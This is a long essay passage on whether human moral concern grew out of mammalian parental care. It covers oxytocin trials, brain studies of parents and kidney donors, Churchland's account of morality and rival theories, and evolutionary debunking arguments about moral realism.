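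Kroll, Schruers and colleagues got a different result in another large replication, *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*. They tested 211 people and combined their results with data from 321 of Declerck's volunteers. Any effect in the pooled data was too small to interest most laboratories, and it did not depend on how trusting people were initially. Kroll's team had not recruited only distrustful people, so they may have had too few to detect the effect Vogt and colleagues found. But within Vogt's low-trust group, the most distrustful men responded no more than the rest, which is unexpected if oxytocin's effect depends on distrust.

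Oxytocin sprays probably do not make people in general more trusting, though they may have a modest effect on some men. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that oxytocin might make these men expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less. Neither change would mean that they cared more about others. Most of the trials also tested only men, which is awkward for an account that begins with mothers.

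### Favouring one's own group

In 2010 and 2011 the Dutch psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that oxytocin made people favour their own group. In the earlier experiments, men given oxytocin were more willing to pay to benefit their own small team, and more likely to act against a rival team when that team threatened them. The later experiments compared attitudes to Dutch people and foreigners. When asked whether they would sacrifice one person to save five, Dutch men given oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone with an Arab or German name than someone with a Dutch one, while men given a placebo made no such distinction.

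De Dreu interpreted the pattern as a tendency to care for and defend one's own group. This would fit Churchland's account, because care for "mine" includes protecting it. It also fits the evidence linking oxytocin to hostility towards outsiders in nursing mice and in Beery's voles. Chen, Martínez and Cheng (2018), in *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain*, expect empathy in general to favour familiar individuals, because it evolved in parental care and close-knit groups.

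However, De Dreu's experiments are no stronger evidence than the early trust studies. Each tested fewer than 100 men, and nobody appears to have repeated them in a registered trial as large as Declerck's. A 2012 meta-analysis found that oxytocin sprays increased trust in members of one's own group (d = 0.43, according to Marsh and colleagues), but found no significant reduction in trust towards outsiders. It drew on the same weak literature as the general trust effect.

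Later experiments also gave mixed results. Marsh and colleagues describe one in which oxytocin alone increased donations to outsiders only among people who scored low on xenophobia. More xenophobic people gave more only if they were also told that their peers were generous. In 2019 De Dreu and others published a study of 480 men in contests between attacking and defending teams. Oxytocin made attackers contribute less to the attack but helped them time their attacks better.

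The idea that oxytocin promotes protection of "mine" can fit almost any of these results if researchers decide afterwards who counted as "mine". They could test it better by measuring this beforehand, perhaps by asking volunteers how close they felt to the people in each group, and predicting that oxytocin would increase help only for the closest. Even a clear result would come from adults sorted into teams for an hour, which may have little to do with how a mother defends her litter.

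### Parents' brains

Evidence that doesn't rely on oxytocin sprays supports the extension account more strongly, although it is less informative about oxytocin. In 2017 Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues published scans of 25 women taken before their first pregnancy and after the birth. Grey matter had shrunk in regions that people use to understand one another, and the change lasted at least two years. Some of these regions also responded more to pictures of a woman's own baby than to pictures of other babies. New fathers showed no comparable shrinkage, so pregnancy itself was the likely cause.

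Pregnancy isn't essential to a parental response. In a 2014 study, Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues scanned the brains of 89 first-time parents while they watched videos of themselves with their infants. Mothers who did most of the childcare had more activity in the amygdala, which helps to detect emotionally important events, than fathers who helped with it. In gay fathers raising a child without a mother, the amygdala responded about as strongly as it did in the mothers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had a closer link between the amygdala and a region involved in reading other people's behaviour.

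This resembles the rodent findings, in which both sexes have the circuit and experience with young strengthens it. But the fathers were not randomly assigned to childcare, and men who were already more responsive may have done more of it. Neither study tested whether parents became more concerned about anyone else. If parental and wider concern share a mechanism, new parents might also respond more to an injured stranger than they did before the birth. Researchers could test this by scanning people at both times, but they would also need to measure whether people helped more.

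### Children deprived of early care

Children who receive care might also become better able to care for others. Tarsha and Narvaez (2023), in *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development*, argue that children need conditions typical of foraging societies, including constant touch, prolonged breastfeeding and several responsive carers. They think these conditions help the oxytocin system develop, which in turn supports empathy. Much of the human evidence is correlational, and families that cuddle their children more differ in many other ways, including their genes.

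A trial in Romania avoids that problem. From 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project randomly assigned 136 young children living in institutions either to foster families or to the usual care. In 2015 Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported on the children's callous-unemotional traits, such as lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings, at about age 12. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than boys given the usual care, but girls showed no such benefit. The carers' responsiveness to a child's distress helped to explain the difference among boys, but their warmth did not.

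This is good evidence that early care affects later concern, at least in boys who have suffered severe deprivation. It is weaker evidence for the extension account, in which concern evolved from the capacity to give care. Concern could have evolved that way and still develop normally in children with poor parents. Children could also learn concern from their parents even if it did not evolve from parental circuits. The importance of responding to distress suggests that children learn something specific from being looked after.

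Studies have not established that oxytocin links the two. In 2005 Alison Wismer Fries and colleagues found that children adopted from orphanages had a smaller rise in urinary oxytocin after playing with their mothers than other children did, but urine measurements have problems similar to those of blood measurements. Studies using oxytocin sprays have not settled the question either. Marsh and colleagues cite a study in which oxytocin increased donations only among people whose parents had rarely withdrawn affection. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a newer study in which oxytocin increased donations among people with more childhood adversity. The two studies measured different experiences, so both could be right, but together they give little reason to expect that the next study will find either pattern.

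### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University who co-wrote the 2020 review, studies people who have given a kidney to a stranger. Donating a kidney is a better measure of concern than sending money in a game, because the donor has major surgery, gets no payment and can't expect the recipient to return the favour.

In 2014 Marsh's team compared 19 donors with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, which responded more to frightened faces, and they were better at recognising fear. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the reverse. In a later study, the donors' generosity fell much less steeply than other people's as the recipient changed from a close friend to a stranger. The partiality Hume noticed seems weaker in these people.

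In the most relevant experiment, published in 2017, Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues scanned donors and matched controls while they read about people in need and saw brief, barely noticeable images of distress. During these images, the donors showed a stronger connection than the controls between the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that helps mother mice to groom their pups. The tract between the two regions also differed in structure between the groups. The team proposed that extraordinary altruism draws on the mammalian system for parental care, which is the extension account's claim applied to strangers.

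Another study, published in 2018, bears on homeostatic coupling. In kidney donors, the anterior insula, which responds to pain and other bodily states, reacted more similarly to a stranger's pain and the donor's own pain than it did in other people. One could describe this as a higher coupling weight for strangers. But distress alone is a poor explanation of donation. The process usually takes months of tests and interviews, and a donor who only wanted to stop feeling bad about kidney patients could stop thinking about them. Donors who complete the process seem to want the patient to get well.

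These studies are small, and the periaqueductal grey is also involved in pain, fear and defence, so activity there does not prove that a parental circuit is involved. The team scanned people who had already donated, so some of the differences may have followed the decision. Donors are also rare, and studying them may not reveal much about ordinary kindness. A stronger test would be to scan the same donors while they looked after infants and while they responded to strangers, and check whether those with the strongest parental response also had the strongest response to strangers.

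### The extension account without human oxytocin

Oxytocin may still affect people even if the human results are set aside, because one dose of spray before a money game is a poor imitation of oxytocin released inside the brain during birth, nursing or years of companionship. In 2023 Cihan Atila and colleagues gave MDMA, a drug that normally releases oxytocin and makes people feel closer to others, to 15 patients with a vasopressin deficiency and 15 healthy people. The patients' oxytocin barely rose, and they felt much less of the usual warmth and empathy. However, whatever damaged their vasopressin system may have affected more than oxytocin, and people who feel close to others don't necessarily help them.

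Without the human oxytocin findings, most of the extension account would be unaffected, including the evolutionary case for parental care, the evidence for a parental circuit in mice and Darwin's version of the claim. Churchland's more specific proposal about the oxytocin-vasopressin network would have to rely on voles and other animals, where the evidence now supports a smaller and more selective role for oxytocin. The best evidence that human concern for strangers draws on parental systems would then be the brain scans of the kidney donors, a few dozen unusually generous people.

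## From attachment to moral norms

Rats carry stray pups back to the nest and voles groom their frightened mates without following rules. Human morality, however, includes many rules, including some that require people to keep promises to those they dislike and deal fairly with strangers. Churchland doesn't think these rules evolved. Her autobiographical chapter, *Patricia Smith Churchland* (2024), describes attachment as the neural platform for norms that people learn after birth.

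### Caring, learning, reading minds and solving problems

In *Braintrust*, Churchland defines morality in terms of four brain processes: caring, learning local practices, recognising other people's states of mind and solving social problems. In a passage quoted in The American Interest (2013), she describes caring as "rooted in attachment to kin and kith".

Care turns into rules mostly through learning. Churchland said in her 2016 talk that this learning depends on the reward system, which links the frontal cortex to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that form habits. A child enjoys approval and dislikes disapproval, so it learns to hold back some impulses and act on others, often by copying its parents without noticing. Her example in the *Dorcas Cummings Lecture* (2014) is how close to stand to someone you have just met. People notice when someone gets the distance wrong, though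 few could say what it should be.

In this account, attachment therefore makes children care what happens to their family and want their family's approval. In Undark's *On Neuroscience and Morality*, an interview about *Conscience*, Churchland said that attachment leads to learning local norms. But a child who wants to please its parents will learn their rules whether or not those rules protect anyone.

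Suppose a girl promises to lend her brother a fishing net. She cares whether he eats, and she has learned that her community looks down on people who break their word. She can tell that he is counting on the net, and if she doesn't bring it, he can tell whether she lied or forgot. If a neighbour then needs the net more urgently, she has to find a solution that both he and her brother will accept. If she had instead made the promise to a trader from another valley, learning, mind-reading and problem-solving would work much as before, but affection would contribute almost nothing.

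Research on children supports the role of learning. In 2013 Bailey House, Joan Silk and colleagues reported on 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including city-dwellers in Los Angeles and foragers in central Africa. When sharing meant giving up food of their own, the youngest children behaved similarly in all six societies. From middle childhood, children behaved more like the adults of their own society and less like children elsewhere.

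### Boats and innate rules

Some psychologists think evolution supplied moral principles as well as care. In *Moral Minds* (2006), Marc Hauser argued that people are born with a universal moral grammar, which lets them judge actions by principles they cannot state, much as speakers follow rules of grammar that nobody taught them.

In *Braintrust*, Churchland replies that a practice can be universal without being innate, and gives the example of boat-building. People in many parts of the world make boats out of wood, but nobody infers that they have a gene for it. Wood floats, is common and is easy to shape, so people who want to cross water independently choose it. Likewise, a group whose members constantly lie will struggle to hunt or trade together, so groups that never met might all come to condemn lying. Solutions can also vary with circumstances. An Arctic people with little timber will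 stretch skins over a light frame, and a people with unusual social problems may have unusual rules.

The anthropological record fits this view well, but it fits Hauser's too. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping kin, returning favours and respecting property. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of strength. Innate rules would produce this agreement, but so would people in different societies finding the same seven obvious solutions to the problems of group life.

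A shared feature that solves no problem would be better evidence of innateness. If boats everywhere had the same useless notch in the stern, we would suspect a cause other than good design. Hauser thought that moral judgement had such features. Most people say it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a man in front of it to save five, and few can explain the difference. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported that 70,000 people in 42 countries ranked cases like these in nearly the same order, although the share who approved of each sacrifice varied a lot. This agreement is the best evidence for a common grammar, but it might also be learned, because people everywhere could find out that anyone willing to push a man to his death is dangerous.

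Churchland also sets a demanding standard for calling behaviour innate. According to Petrenko's (2012) review of *Braintrust*, Churchland requires a strong link between gene and behaviour in all environments, with a short, well-understood pathway connecting them. Petrenko objects that this standard would have ruled out Darwin's theory, since Darwin knew nothing of genetics. The *Metapsychology* review of *Braintrust* questions whether any serious scientist still expects to match single genes to complex behaviour. Uehara (2014), in *Churchland's Argument against Moral Nativism*, found Churchland's overall case unclear.

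Part of the problem is that she denies that specific rules are innate but accepts an innate disposition to care, and nobody has traced a full pathway from genes to either. Her boat example is a better argument because it doesn't require an impossible standard of proof, but it shows only that universality is weak evidence for innate rules.

### Strangers and people we dislike

The main objection to Churchland's account is that morality often requires impartiality, while attachment is partial. A judge who loves her son has a motive to acquit him, but she morally ought to leave the case to someone else, and loving him more would make that harder.

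Churchland's answer is partly historical. For most of the past 200,000 years or so, she says, people lived in small groups where everybody knew everybody. They needed ways to settle quarrels, survive shortages, look after orphans and share food, and could learn most of these by imitation. Explicit rules became useful once groups grew much beyond 150 members, and especially once farming led to towns. Trade raised further questions. If one family makes hooks and another makes nets, both gain by swapping, but they have to agree on what is fair. She said on the podcast *Bioethics Bytes* that people solved such problems together and so created institutions to deal with property, inheritance and wrongdoers.

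She also told Carroll about a norm between enemies. When two Inuit men fell out, often over a woman, each took a day or so to compose a nasty song about the other. Everyone gathered in the igloo to hear the songs, and after that the quarrel had to stop, because a community on the edge of starvation could not risk its hunters killing each other.

The song duel shows how enemies can come under a common rule, but care explains little of it. The two men did not have to like each other, and their neighbours needed both alive whether or not they were fond of them. Churchland could reply that the neighbours did care, at least about the children whom the hunters fed. But the further a rule extends beyond the family, the more its explanation relies on learning and problem-solving rather than attachment.

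### Rules for when altruism fails

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher starts from this gap between care and rules. He argues that our ancestors were altruistic enough to live together but not enough to do so smoothly. They often ignored one another's needs and then spent hours making peace, as chimpanzees do by grooming. Eventually people became able to give themselves commands and obey them, and groups began to agree on rules for the occasions when altruism failed. Kitcher calls ethics a social technology, an idea close to Churchland's comparison with boats.

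In Kitcher's theory, altruism varies in intensity, which resembles a coupling weight, and in the range of people and situations it covers. Rules should therefore cluster where feelings are too weak or too narrow. The extension account doesn't predict this by itself, since it is only about whom people will want to help. Churchland's list of early moral problems fits Kitcher's prediction well. Hungry people are tempted to keep food for themselves, and orphans have lost the adults who were most attached to them.

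Parental duty looks like a counterexample to Kitcher's account. Van Schaik and colleagues note that people, including children, regard looking after one's own child as a moral obligation, although most parents want to do it anyway. Kitcher could answer that some parents don't, as Europe's foundling homes showed, and that the rule exists for them.

Kitcher and Churchland also differ over motives. Kitcher thinks that people probably obeyed the earliest rules because they feared punishment, and that solidarity and respect came to matter later. If so, a group might have kept its rules about sharing meat even when its members felt little for one another. Nobody can observe the first rules, so this part of his theory is about as hard to test as Churchland's account of the first mammals.

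### Commitments between partners

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies children and apes, accepts that sympathy evolved from parental care. But in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he traces fairness and obligation to collaboration. By about 400,000 years ago, he suggests, humans had to forage with partners or go hungry. Partners formed a "we" with a joint goal and saw that they could swap roles, so they came to regard each other as equally deserving. Each could hold the other to the task. Later, whole cultures became a larger "we" whose norms bound every member.

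One of Churchland's own examples illustrates what he thinks is missing from attachment. She describes ravens that lead wolves to a carcass guarded by a grizzly bear. The wolves drive off the bear, and then the ravens gather and drive off the wolves. The evidence that ravens do this deliberately is mostly anecdotal, but she uses the story to show that animals can cooperate without a bond. They can also cooperate without obligation. Human partners would feel betrayed if they were treated this way, but the ravens haven't cheated the wolves, because neither side had made a commitment.

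Tomasello therefore predicts that working together creates a claim to a fair share, in addition to any fondness between the partners. In 2011 he, Katharina Hamann and colleagues had pairs of three-year-olds pull in rewards, and arranged for one child to get more than the other. The child with more was more likely to even out the rewards when the two had pulled together than when they had worked separately, side by side. Chimpanzees shared little, and about the same amount in both cases. In a 2009 study by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues, a more attractive game tempted young children away from one they were playing with an adult. Children who had agreed to play with the adult were more likely to say something, look at the adult or hand over the toy before they left.

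Three-year-olds also enforce norms when they are not involved. Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2012 that children protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game, but mainly if it belonged to their own group. When a puppet damaged someone's property, they protested whichever group it came from. Attachment alone does not easily explain why a child would hold an outsider to a moral rule. However, children have had time to learn a good deal from adults by age three, and most of these children were German, so the pattern may not hold in other cultures.

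Concern seems to appear earlier than commitment, as the extension account predicts. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Tomasello found that 22 of 24 toddlers aged 18 months helped an unfamiliar adult at least once, for example by picking up a dropped clothes peg. In 2012 Robert Hepach and colleagues measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while the children watched someone in need. The pupils narrowed again whether the child or someone else helped, but stayed wide if nobody did. The children apparently wanted the person to be helped, even if someone else did the helping.

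### Condemning acts that hurt nobody

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, agrees with Churchland that morality rests on feeling but thinks care is only one of its foundations. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he adds fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each foundation is an evolved readiness to react to certain situations, and a culture can develop or neglect that readiness. Haidt traces the care foundation to the need to protect vulnerable children, so on his theory the extension account would explain only one of the six foundations, even if it is right.

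Jonathan Haidt expects people to condemn some acts that harm no one. In 1993 he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told stories about such acts to 360 people in Brazil and the United States. In one, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. American college students mostly found this disgusting but permissible, while poorer people in both countries tended to call it wrong.

Concern for victims might still be involved. Haidt later wrote that in more than a third of cases people claimed somebody was harmed, for instance because the family would fall ill. He thinks they made up a victim to justify a reaction they already had. Kurt Gray, another psychologist, thinks they did perceive harm, and that all moral judgement involves a perceived victim. If Gray is right, even a taboo about dog meat may draw on the same concern as a rule against hitting children.

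Churchland objects that Haidt has no evidence from genetics or neuroscience that the foundations on his list are innate. The list also changed in 2023, when Mohammad Atari, Haidt and others split fairness into equality and proportionality after surveys in many countries, though the underlying brain systems had probably not changed. Churchland can explain the dog story, because children can learn a ban on eating dogs through their reward system as easily as a ban on lying. But if approval and disapproval are enough to establish a norm, care need not influence what the norm forbids.

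### Morality without empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees with Churchland about innateness. His *Is Morality Innate* (2007) argues that morality is a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes. But in two 2011 papers, he denied that morality is based on empathy, by which he means feeling what one takes another person to feel. People condemn tax fraud without picturing a victim, and they condemn thefts from themselves, when there is no other victim to empathise with. Prinz thinks moral judgements express emotions such as anger, guilt and disgust, which a culture attaches to particular acts.

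Empathy can make people less fair. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants read about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her ahead of other children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her ahead, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

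This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base fairness on homeostatic coupling, because a stronger response to one child led people to wrong the others. It is less serious for Churchland, since people can care about someone without sharing that person's feelings, and can care about the other children on the list if they think of them.

Prinz's account also predicts that anger will uphold norms among people with no attachment to one another, and the evidence for this is good. Petrenko describes an experiment from *Braintrust* in which people played for money in groups and could pay to punish players who contributed too little. The great majority did so at least once, and contributions rose sharply. Anger at free-riders seems to have been the motive. The evidence for disgust is weaker. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled experiments in which people made moral judgements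 while, for example, smelling something foul. Disgust made the judgements only slightly harsher, and the effect disappeared after they corrected for publication bias.

### Acting for reasons

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagined a kind man who has lost his sympathy for others because of his own sorrows, but still helps people because he ought to. Kant thought the man's help had moral worth only then. Kant also argued that it is wrong to borrow money on a false promise to repay it, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises. This argument does not depend on anyone's feelings, so it applies to enemies as well as friends.

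Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, locates morality in the ability to step back from a motive and ask whether it is a good reason to act. On this view, a devoted mother who never asked this would have care without morality. Gordon (2019) makes a similar objection in a review of *Conscience*, arguing that people can examine a feeling and decide to resist it, however hard-wired it may be.

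No experiment can settle what gives an act moral worth, but Kantians should also expect arguments to change what people do, even towards those they have no attachment to. In 2020 Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported on 1,332 university students who had discussed either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Meat fell from 52% to 45% of campus food purchases among those who had discussed it, while the other group's purchases did not change. But the students could also watch a video in favour of vegetarianism, so pity for the animals may partly explain the drop.

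Churchland told Carroll that moral decisions always involve emotions, and that decent people sometimes show mercy that a rule would not allow. Carroll asked whether a complicated enough rule could cover every exception, and she answered that we are not clever enough to write one. She added that Confucians and Buddhists manage without absolute commandments and are not noticeably more immoral than Christians or Jews. These are good replies to anyone who wants a fixed list of rules, but they do not answer Korsgaard, because someone who asks whether a case calls for mercy is already stepping back from a motive and judging it.

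### Whether care is necessary, and whether it is enough

The claim that morality needs care could mean that no species could have developed morality without care, that no child could grow up moral without it, or that nobody can act morally without feeling it at the time. The third claim is too strong, since people keep promises to those they strongly dislike. Churchland needs only the first two. She thinks "moral" has clear and borderline cases, just as "vegetable" clearly covers carrots but only arguably covers parsley, so she does not try to define it by conditions that every moral act must meet.

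Psychopathy can be used to test the claim that children learn norms because they are attached to those who teach them. Churchland told Undark that about 1% of people feel no guilt, shame or remorse and cannot form lasting attachments. If the claim is right, such people should learn norms badly. In 1995 James Blair asked inmates of British secure hospitals whether certain acts would still be wrong if the authorities allowed them. Most inmates distinguished hitting another child from talking in class, but those with psychopathy said both would still be wrong, perhaps to impress the staff.

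In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half the acts on a list were morally wrong. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners identified those acts, although prisoners with the greatest emotional deficits did somewhat worse. People with very little attachment to others can apparently still learn what others condemn, but they seem to lack a reason to comply when they could get away with disobeying.

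Even this may not be due to missing care. Prinz points out that psychopathy blunts emotions in general, including the guilt and fear that restrain other people. Some philosophers have turned to autism for a cleaner comparison. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that many autistic people find others' feelings hard to read but are highly conscientious, and she took this to support Kant. But failing to notice that someone is upset is different from not caring about it, and many autistic people care a great deal once they know. Kennett's cases are better evidence for Churchland's decision to list caring and mind-reading separately than for Kant's view.

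Care is only one of Churchland's four processes, and she does not claim that it is enough by itself. It is less clear whether all four together are enough. Slaveholders in the American South loved their children and learned the customs of their neighbours. They understood the people they enslaved well enough to control them by threatening to sell their families, and they were good at solving the problems of a plantation society. Their moral code had strict rules about honesty and honour among themselves, but it excluded the millions of people who were enslaved.

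The campaign against slavery appealed to family feeling. In 1787 Josiah Wedgwood's pottery produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", and campaigners wrote at length about mothers separated from their children. They also appealed to reason, arguing that nobody who claimed liberty as a natural right could consistently deny it to others. Because they used both, we cannot tell from their success how much the widening of care contributed.

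## Whether the origin of concern can justify it

A slaveholder who loved his own children and an abolitionist who pitied other people's children had inherited the same capacity for care. If the extension account is true, it helps to explain both men, but it doesn't settle which of them was right. Where concern came from is a separate question from whether we ought to have it, and for whom.

### "Is" and "ought"

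In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs and then switch, without explanation, from "is" to "ought". He could not see how the one could follow from the other. On the usual modern reading, he meant that purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. If natural selection made mothers care for their infants, it doesn't follow that they ought to, just as the evolution of infanticide in male mice doesn't show that males ought to kill infants. Each argument needs a further premise, such as that we ought to do whatever selection shaped us to do, and hardly anyone believes that.

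Churchland accepts the logical point but thinks it rules out very little. According to Opderbeck (2020), she argues in *Braintrust* that Hume excluded only deduction, and that people can reach an "ought" by weighing what they know, perceive and feel. Someone with a horrendous toothache infers that she ought to see a dentist by considering the pain, the fee and her other plans for the day, not by proving it like a theorem. Churchland told Carroll that moral decisions also involve satisfying many constraints at once, though nobody really understands how the brain does this. Groeger (2011) quotes her as calling the route from "I care, I value" to the solution of a moral problem "a messy practical business".

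The toothache example works because the sufferer wants the pain to stop. An ascetic with the same toothache who welcomed pain as a penance might reasonably stay at home. The inference therefore relies on a value as well as on facts. Churchland seems to grant this. When Carroll said that we need some input besides descriptive facts, she agreed, and said that it could come from a person's reward system and hypothalamus, whether or not that person was a scientist.

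This describes well how people decide, but it doesn't answer the objection. A slaveholder deciding whether to sell a family also weighed the facts against his needs and values. He could reason carefully and still reach a monstrous conclusion, because he gave the family's interests almost no weight. To criticise him, we have to say he should have given those interests more weight, and we can't show that by explaining where his values came from. Better information might have changed some slaveholders' minds, but many already knew how much a sale would hurt the family.

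Biology can still rule out some norms. Churchland told Carroll, as an example, that people could not follow a rule requiring parents to boil and eat their firstborn. A rule that nobody can follow is a bad one, but human nature rules out fewer norms than her example suggests. Some parents under the Inca empire gave up children for sacrifice, and slavery lasted for thousands of years. Churchland denies that brain science can establish a general moral theory such as utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall.

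### When an origin discredits a belief

If the origin of our concern can't justify it, perhaps that origin can't count against it either. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, we would still have to examine Marx's reasons to find out whether he was right.

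But Kahane thinks origins do matter when the process that produced a belief had no connection with its truth and the believer has no other support for it. Someone who remembers forming an opinion by tossing a coin should give it up. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Learning that you had secretly been given this pill would not show that Napoleon won, but Joyce says it should put your belief "on the dubious list" (quoted in Sinclair, *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*). You could then look up Waterloo in a history book. We have no comparable way to check our most basic moral beliefs, so a doubtful origin may do them more damage.

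Applied to care for children, the debunking argument runs as follows:

1. We believe that we ought to care for our children because selection gave our ancestors a strong tendency to do so.
2. Selection favoured this tendency because it led to more surviving descendants, and would have favoured it whether or not the belief was true.
3. If a process unconnected with the truth produced a belief, and we have no independent support for the belief, we are not justified in holding it.
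4. We have no independent support for this belief.
5. So we are not justified in believing that we ought to care for our children.

This would not show the belief is false or give anyone a reason to neglect a child. Joyce applies the argument to all moral beliefs, but thinks we could keep them as useful fictions. In *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, Joyce (2013) says the most promising debunking argument is a modest one, meant to shift the burden of proof.

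### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) uses similar premises to argue against moral realism. She defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes, and argues that selection has enormously influenced those attitudes. A bird may feel some pull towards feeding its chicks. Humans feel similar pulls, and can also reflect on them and judge that a child's need is a reason to help. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that they had to kill another man's infants, and women might not hold it against them. Realists have to explain how selection's influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

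If selection had no relation to the truth about values, it pushed our values as wind and tide push a boat bound for Bermuda, and only astonishing luck could have brought us to the truth. Street doesn't think reflection could have corrected our course, because we can test a value only against our other values, and selection influenced those too.

The claim that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring left more descendants because they provided that care, whether or not the judgement was true. The simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to treat outsiders as mattering less. Realists who think this tendency is mistaken can't say that it evolved because it was correct.

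Hamilton's rule illustrates the gap between fitness and moral truth. The rule gives less weight to a benefit to a cousin than to the same benefit to a brother, even though a cousin's toothache hurts just as much. Selection may have matched our concern to relatedness, but almost nobody, on reflection, thinks relatedness makes a pain better or worse.

The first premise determines how much of morality this threatens. In *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, Isserow argues that a debunking argument is only as strong as the evidence for its evolutionary hypothesis, and finds the evidence for the usual hypotheses weak. That seems fair for morality as a whole, especially if Churchland is right that people learn their norms. It is less convincing for parental care, whose evolution and brain mechanisms biologists understand fairly well. The debunking argument would still apply to concern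 for strangers if that concern were an accidental by-product of parental care because, as Kahane points out, an evolutionary accident is no more likely than an adaptation to track the moral truth.

### Replies from realists and anti-realists

Some realists think selection did track moral truth, at least in part. Sterelny and Fraser propose that moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. People who understood these facts would have dealt with one another more successfully, so selection could have favoured true moral beliefs much as it favoured true beliefs about predators. This account fits promise-keeping better than care for a newborn, who can't yet cooperate with anyone. Slaveholders are also a problem for the account, because they cooperated very effectively with one another. A realist needs to explain why cooperation that includes everybody is better.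 If the explanation ultimately depends on our attitudes, the view is no longer realism in Street's sense.

Sinclair's reply does not require selection to have favoured true moral beliefs. Suppose someone judges an act of torture wrong because it causes unwanted agony. If the agony makes the act wrong, she is responding to the right thing, however her capacity for judgement evolved. Likewise, a father who gets up for a crying baby responds to its distress. If that distress gives him a reason to help, it is no accident that he believes he has one.

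This reply assumes some moral truths to show that we could know them. Sinclair thinks that is legitimate, because it is up to debunkers to show that our judgements are insensitive to the truth. But lions capable of moral argument could defend infanticide in the same way, by assuming that a rival's cubs ought to die. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, thinks the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced, because whether our evolved values are roughly correct depends on whether a basic claim, such as that pain is bad, is true.

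Another reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes this response as common. Selection presumably also shaped what we count as good evidence, so if its influence undermines realism about reasons for action, it may also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Few people want to say that what counts as evidence depends on our attitudes, but Street later accepted something close to this.

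Street's own solution is anti-realism. On one version, an evaluative judgement is true for a person if it would survive scrutiny against everything else that person values. Most parents' belief that their children's lives matter would easily pass. It is no coincidence that selection encouraged this true belief, because selection also helped to supply the values they test it against. People can still be mistaken. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would abandon that view after comparing it with his other values, but he might not abandon it. On this view, a tyrant whose values were consistent and included no concern for his victims would have no reason to spare them, which many realists find harder to believe than their own side of the dilemma.

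Churchland seems closer to the anti-realists. In a line from *Braintrust* on the Gifford Lectures website, she writes that morality is "as real as it can be" because it is real social behaviour. Slave auctions were also real social behaviour, so being real in this sense can't make a practice right.

### Favouring one's own

Street lists the belief that we owe more to our own children than to strangers among the judgements that selection probably encouraged. Because of the is-ought gap, we can't infer that favouring one's own is right from the fact that it is natural, though some people might. Others might conclude that it is baseless because selection produced it. Churchland doesn't infer that it is right because it is natural, and Clipsham reports that in one talk she acknowledged that caring for "me and mine" falls short of "real morality".

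In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire from which you could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, or his chambermaid. Godwin thought you should save the archbishop even if the chambermaid was your mother, and asked what magic there was in the word "my".

The philosopher Peter Singer reached a similar position by drawing on evolutionary biology. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that altruism began with kin and with people who returned favours, and that reasoning then extended it further. Someone who has to defend his conduct to his whole group can't just say that it benefits him, because he needs a reason the others could accept. That means counting their interests equally with his own. It then seems arbitrary to stop at the edge of the group, and Singer would extend equal consideration to every creature that can suffer.

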